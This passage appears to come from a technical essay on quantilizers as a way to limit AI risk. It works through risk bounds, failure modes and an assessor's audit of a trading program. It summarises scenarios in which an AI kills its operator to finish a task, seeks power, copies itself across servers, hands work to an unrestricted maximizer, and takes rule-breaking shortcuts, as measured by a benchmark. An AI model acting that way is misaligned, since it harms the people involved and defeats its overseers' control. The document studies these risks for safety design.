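| Quantilize each day, q = 0.1 | 6,510 | 10¹⁰⁰ |

For the same ratio of ten, quantilizing the whole run gives about three times the improvement of quantilizing each day. But the improvement is only 12% of the total, and over 10,000 days it would be 1.2%. Selecting whole policies works better if some policies are consistently better than others. If the differences in profit came entirely from strategies that each trader follows every day, the top tenth would earn about 6,510 over the 100 days.

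If each catastrophe is caused by a single step, P is at most Tp, so the risk of quantilizing the whole run is at most Tp/q. Quantilizing each step with the same q has the same limit and earns nearly twice as much in the table. A designer who is confident that each catastrophe has a single-step cause therefore has a good reason to quantilize each step, but if that assumption is wrong, there may be no meaningful bound on the risk.

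Estimating P also takes a lot of data. A target of 0.1% with q = 0.1 requires about 30,000 independent runs without a catastrophe. If one run is a year of trading, a firm with 200 traders would need 150 years, even if their mistakes were independent. Counting days instead of years doesn't shorten this. For P to be at most 0.0001 over 250 days, p must be at most 0.0000004, and checking that takes 7.5 million days without a catastrophe, which is again 30,000 years of one trader's work.

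Estimates for single steps don't determine P. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1% if the failures always occur in the same runs, 63% if they are independent, and 100% if no run has more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a language-model agent's confidence can be accurate at every step but not for the whole task. It adds that whether a step succeeded may depend on later events, and that sampling whole runs takes a lot of computation.

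An imitator's errors accumulate as well. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) proves a bound on this while comparing an agent with a version that keeps only a compressed record of its past. If the two agents' choices differ by a total variation distance of at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before, their whole runs differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε.

For an imitator with ε = 0.00001 per token, the distance over a 1,000-token answer is at most about 0.01. Quantilizing whole answers with q = 0.1 can then add up to 10 percentage points to the risk. The theorem also requires the limit on ε to hold after every history that both agents can reach, and an imitator is least reliable after unusual histories.

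### Spending the selection on a few steps

A designer can also quantilize only some steps and sample from D in the rest. If step t uses a fraction q_t, the ratio for the whole run is at most 1 divided by the product of all the q_t. A trading program could use q = 0.1 for one major decision in a year and q = 1 for every other decision, and the bound for the year would be 10P. With three major decisions at q = 0.5, the bound would be 8P.

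The program doesn't have to predict which days will matter. It can choose each q_t when the day comes, as long as the product never falls below the limit for the whole run. Once the product reaches the limit, the program has to copy the traders until the run ends.

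## Checking the premises that the arithmetic does not show

A designer can keep the probability ratio within its limit for a whole run and still misjudge the risk, because the ratio measures only how often the program takes an action. The p/q bound also assumes that an action is as dangerous when the program takes it as when a person does. If the program makes each action up to m times as dangerous, the bound becomes mp/q. If an action that is never harmful when people take it becomes harmful when the program does, no value of m is large enough, and the firm's records imply no bound.

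### Plans that people would abandon

Suppose the firm's traders start to build up a huge bet on falling prices on one day in 1,000. In 99 of 100 such cases, they close the bet when the market begins to become unstable, and in the remaining case the market crashes. The crash rate in their records is therefore p = 0.00001. A program that has learned only how to open the bet, and never closes it early, crashes the market every time it opens one, so its actual p is 0.001. With q = 0.1, the limit on the risk calculated from the records is 0.01%, but the real limit is 1%.

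The designer can avoid this by treating the whole plan, including the conditions for stopping, as the action. But trading records may not show why people stop. If a trader closes her position because a colleague calls to ask what she is doing, a policy learned only from her orders leaves out that call.

### Other people's reactions

An order can also be more dangerous because it came from the program. Other firms may copy a program that has a good record, or sell ahead of it once they can predict its orders. A manager who would question a strange order from a junior trader may assume there is a good reason for the same order when it comes from the program.

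Running many copies of the program makes this worse. Suppose 200 firms each have a 1% chance of selling heavily on a given day, so about two sell on an average day. If all 200 switch to the same program with q = 0.1 and it ranks heavy selling first, about 20 sell on the same day. Each firm's p comes from days when people made the other firms' decisions, so its bound doesn't cover a crash that requires 20 firms to sell at once.

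### Harm done while ranking the actions

The proof counts only the harm done by the action that the quantilizer takes. To rank the actions, the system first has to evaluate their consequences, and the evaluation can do harm too. If a firm scores 1,000 candidate policies by trying each for a day in the real market, it runs all the dangerous ones. The risk is up to 1,000p before the quantilizer has chosen anything.

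A simulator avoids live trials, but one good enough to rank plans for a superhuman task may contain a powerful optimizer, which the bound does not restrain. A designer may also want to replace sampling with a search, since a q of one in a million takes about a million draws. The designer could train the search system against a second system that predicts whether an action came from the search or from D. The bound would then cover only the differences between the search's actions and samples from D that the second system can detect.

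A search can also corrupt the list of candidates. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, asks whether a superintelligence could add thousands of trivial variations of one dangerous plan. The reply is that the candidates come from a learned approximation of people the designer trusts, and the superintelligence only picks from the best candidates. This answer holds as long as the optimizer has no influence on the list. If 9,000 of 10,000 candidates are variants of the dangerous plan, p is 0.9 and no choice of q helps.

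### Butterfly effects

Even with an honest list and a safe simulator, p may be much larger than it looks if ordinary actions have the enormous distant consequences that Taylor worried about. Her example of a cost function is how much worse an action is expected to turn out than doing nothing, or zero if it is expected to turn out better. The benefits of some actions don't offset the costs of others, so the average cost under D can be huge even if people do no harm on balance.

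Suppose one ordinary trade in 1,000 leads to a war decades later, and another one in 1,000 prevents a war. These effects cancel out on average, but the probability p of causing a war is still 0.001, so the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 10%.

Whether the risk approaches 10% depends on how far ahead the system can predict. If it forecasts only the next month, its ranking of trades is unrelated to wars, and it starts and prevents them as often as the traders do. But if it can predict the wars, and they are profitable for the firm, the top 1% of trades includes all those that start a war and none that prevent one. One in ten of the trades it chooses from then starts a war, and no prevented wars offset the harm.

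So the problem gets worse as prediction improves. Taylor left open how serious it would be in practice and whether the "false thermodynamic miracles" proposal might help. In that proposal, an agent plans as if an extremely improbable physical event had occurred.

For present systems, a designer can define the catastrophe narrowly, such as a market crash within a month of the trade. That makes p possible to estimate and small enough to be useful, but the resulting claim doesn't cover later harm.

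### Handing the task to a maximizer

A quantilizer could also start another program that has no such limits. If an action drawn from D hands the task to a maximizer with probability d, the quantilizer does so with probability at most d/q.

The worst case is plausible here because a maximizer is very good at raising U, so actions that start one will tend to rank near the top. The risk then comes close to its bound. If traders set up an unsupervised profit-maximizing program in one decision out of 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may set one up as much as 1% of the time. If they do it in one decision out of 50, the quantilizer may do it every time.

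Traders already run optimization software every day, so d depends on what counts as delegation. A spreadsheet that finds the cheapest way to fill an order is harmless, and a person reads the result. The same command could be much more dangerous if it came from a program with far more computing power and nobody watching, which again breaks the assumption of equal harm. If traders start handing whole tasks to AI agents, d will also rise, because a model trained on their newer records will delegate more often.

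One form of delegation, in which a quantilizer rewrites itself as a maximizer, is naturally rare under a human base distribution. People don't have a quantilizer's sampling rule to rewrite, so records of their actions contain no examples of this. A model trained to imitate people could assign the action any probability only by error.

### The murderous shortcut

Harder goals can raise the share of harmful plans among the successful ones. This is a form of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or preventing a shutdown. Kwa (2024), in *The murderous shortcut*, illustrates it with a game in which an agent has to place N Lego bricks in a row while a human operator is present. At each step, the agent does one of four things at random:

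- it places a normal brick, with probability 1/4;
- it places a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4;
- it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick, with probability b = 10⁻²⁰, because safety training has made this extremely rare;
- it does nothing, with the remaining probability of almost 1/2, and the tower fails.

Kwa then considers only the runs that complete the tower. This amounts to a quantilizer whose q is the probability of success under D.

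In one version of the game, wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, so killing the operator brings no lasting advantage. The chance that a successful run includes a killing is about 2bN, which stays negligible until N approaches 10²⁰.

In the other version, the clumsy operator knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only a normal brick works, and the chance of getting one is 1/4 at each step. Once the operator is dead, either kind works, so the chance rises to 1/2. Each step after the killing therefore doubles the chance of success relative to a run in which the operator lives. Summing over all the steps at which the agent could press the button gives odds of about 4b × 2^N to 1 that a successful run includes a killing.

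| Bricks | Killing in a successful run, wobbly bricks allowed | Killing in a successful run, operator topples wobbly towers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0045% |
| 65 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60% |
| 75 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 99.9% |

For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to push b down to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. Kwa reports similar results if the operator topples the tower only some of the time, if the agent can kill only on its first turn, or if the task is a maze with a shortcut that involves killing and halves the distance. These results arise because the action widens the agent's later options. Kwa's real-world example is an AI system that copies itself onto 1,000 servers.

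The game doesn't contradict the p/q bound. Under D, the agent kills the operator in about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its attempts at 75 bricks, but in the second version it completes the tower only once in about 10⁴² attempts. The bound is therefore almost 10²⁴, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A 0.01-quantilizer would keep the risk below 10⁻¹⁶, but it would practically never finish the tower. The bound also exceeds 1 in the version where wobbly bricks are allowed, even though the risk there is tiny, so a useless bound isn't evidence that a task is dangerous.

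The result also depends on the builder picking bricks blindly. Suppose D instead imitates a competent person who places a normal brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one 1% of the time, with b unchanged. This person finishes 75 bricks in 47% of attempts, so a quantilizer with q = 0.47 can succeed every time, with a risk of at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The risk still grows exponentially, but a killing becomes more likely than not only at about 4,100 bricks.

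Kwa wrote the post partly in response to Rob Bensinger's view that most plans for a very ambitious goal are unsafe. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes Bensinger's version, in which someone draws a random plan from all writable plans, weighted by length, and knows only that it would achieve something like a fast emulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that executing the plan would very probably kill everyone. The essay argues, however, that such conclusions need assumptions about how an AI system chooses its plans. For a quantilizer, the choice of D is such an assumption, and a model of careful researchers is very different from a distribution over all writable plans. Kwa also warns that the game leaves out oversight and how real systems select plans, and finds it more interesting than directly concerning.

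### Turner's theorem on seeking power

A theorem by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli may look like a more general objection. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, they prove that many decision rules, including quantilizers, tend to keep their options open for most utility functions. Turner and Tadepalli count this, along with staying alive, as seeking power.

Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. We can assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in six ways. A maximizer survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The table applies the same count to a quantilizer whose base distribution gives each outcome a probability of 1/3.

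| q | Assignments that make survival likelier | Assignments that make death likelier | Assignments that make them equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In general, suppose the outcomes that require power include n copies of those that don't. Then at least n times as many assignments make the quantilizer favour the first group as make it favour the second. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

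- there are finitely many options, each of which is an outcome or a lottery over outcomes;
- the base distribution gives every option the same probability;
- swapping the outcomes in one group for their copies in the other leaves the full set of options unchanged;
- "most" refers to the number of ways to rearrange the utilities, however likely a designer is to choose any of them.

The uniform base distribution removes any conflict with the p/q bound. If 99 of 100 options require power, a sample from D is one of them 99% of the time. The same is true of the quantilizer at q = 1, where it doesn't optimize. With p = 0.99, the bound is at least 0.99 for every q, so it provides almost no protection.

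Choosing outcomes uniformly is also very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. Reaching most destinations requires a working car and an open road, but turning the wheel at random soon puts the car in a ditch.

With a human base distribution, the conclusion can be reversed. If people pick a power-seeking option once in 1,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one at most 1% of the time, whatever its utility function. The proof does not apply because it requires a decision rule that depends only on the options' utilities and their number, and this quantilizer also uses their unequal probabilities. At q = 0.001, though, the quantilizer could pick a power-seeking option every time.

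Turner (2022) interprets the theorems as a serious warning and predicts, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system a reason to take over the world. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to many theorems of this type and works them out for two other models, including Turner's earlier one for maximizers. For a quantilizer, the most relevant question is how often its actual base distribution produces power-seeking actions, which has to be measured.

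*Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 benchmark, measures something close to this in current language-model agents. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that helps with the task but breaks a rule. Agents rarely took the shortcut overall, and the cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. The adjusted rate was 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5. If these models served as base distributions with q = 0.1, the bound on the probability of rule-breaking would be 18% for Qwen 3.5 but above 100%, and therefore useless, for Gemini 3 Flash. These shortcuts are not catastrophes, and because they cluster in particular tasks, the average over these seven may not predict the rate on another task well.

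### A worked audit

Suppose a firm asks an assessor to approve 1,000 episodes of trading, each one day long. It claims that the base catastrophe probability p is 0.000001 per episode, that the imitator's total variation distance ε from the traders is at most 0.00001 per episode, and that any catastrophe has its cause within one episode. The risks then add up, and the total for T episodes is at most

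T × (p + ε)/q = 1,000 × 0.000011/q = 0.011/q.

| q | Bound as claimed | Bound with a perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 (no information) | 10% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If every input is right, the firm has shown that the risk is at most 11% at q = 0.1, but it has shown no limit on the risk at q = 0.01. No q brings the bound below 1.1%, so a target lower than that requires a better imitator or fewer episodes.

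The assessor should ask how the firm arrived at p. Estimating it by counting alone would require about three million independent episodes without a catastrophe, so the firm has probably multiplied the rate of some smaller event by an estimate of how often such events become catastrophes. The assessor needs the evidence for both factors. The result would not show whether outsiders had prevented catastrophes. If the exchange halted trading several times when a crash was about to happen, those days are recorded as days without a crash, and p depends on the exchange stepping in again.

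The assessor should examine the imitator's error most closely, because it accounts for ten-elevenths of the bound. A review of 300,000 of the imitator's draws that found no plainly inhuman actions would support the claimed ε for those actions. It would not support ε for errors that look human, so the assessor should ask for a separate argument about them. The assessor should also ask for tests in market conditions that the training data lacks, because an imitator that departs from the traders only after an unprecedented event will pass every test on ordinary days.

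To check q, the assessor needs a log of every candidate the system drew, including those it discarded, and the share that passed the threshold. The firm's own staff can weaken the limit without changing q. If they ask the system for five plans each morning and use the most impressive one, each plan still comes from a 0.1-quantilizer, but the maximum probability ratio rises from 10 to 50 and the bound on the probability of catastrophe rises from 11% to 55%.

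To check the number of episodes, the assessor should ask how many copies of the program will run and what carries over from one day to the next. If 50 branch offices each run a copy, the 1,000 episodes become 50,000 and the bound rises to 5.5. If the program keeps its holdings or notes overnight, a catastrophe can build up over weeks while each day's record looks harmless, and adding the risks of separate days is no longer valid.

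U doesn't appear in the formula, so the assessor needs no proof that it is accurate. But someone should check how the system computes U, and in particular whether the scoring process can place orders or send messages. If scoring the plans has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each episode, it adds about a percentage point to the total risk over 1,000 episodes, and none of the firm's four numbers would include that increase.

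The remaining assumption is that an action does as much harm when the program takes it as when a trader does. If the program carries through bets that traders abandon 99 times in 100, p is effectively 0.0001, and the bound at q = 0.1 rises from 11% to 110%. The assessor should ask for the program's stopping rules and for a trial that randomly assigns small orders to the program or a trader. A few thousand orders might reveal a difference in everyday losses, but detecting a difference in crashes would take millions of episodes.
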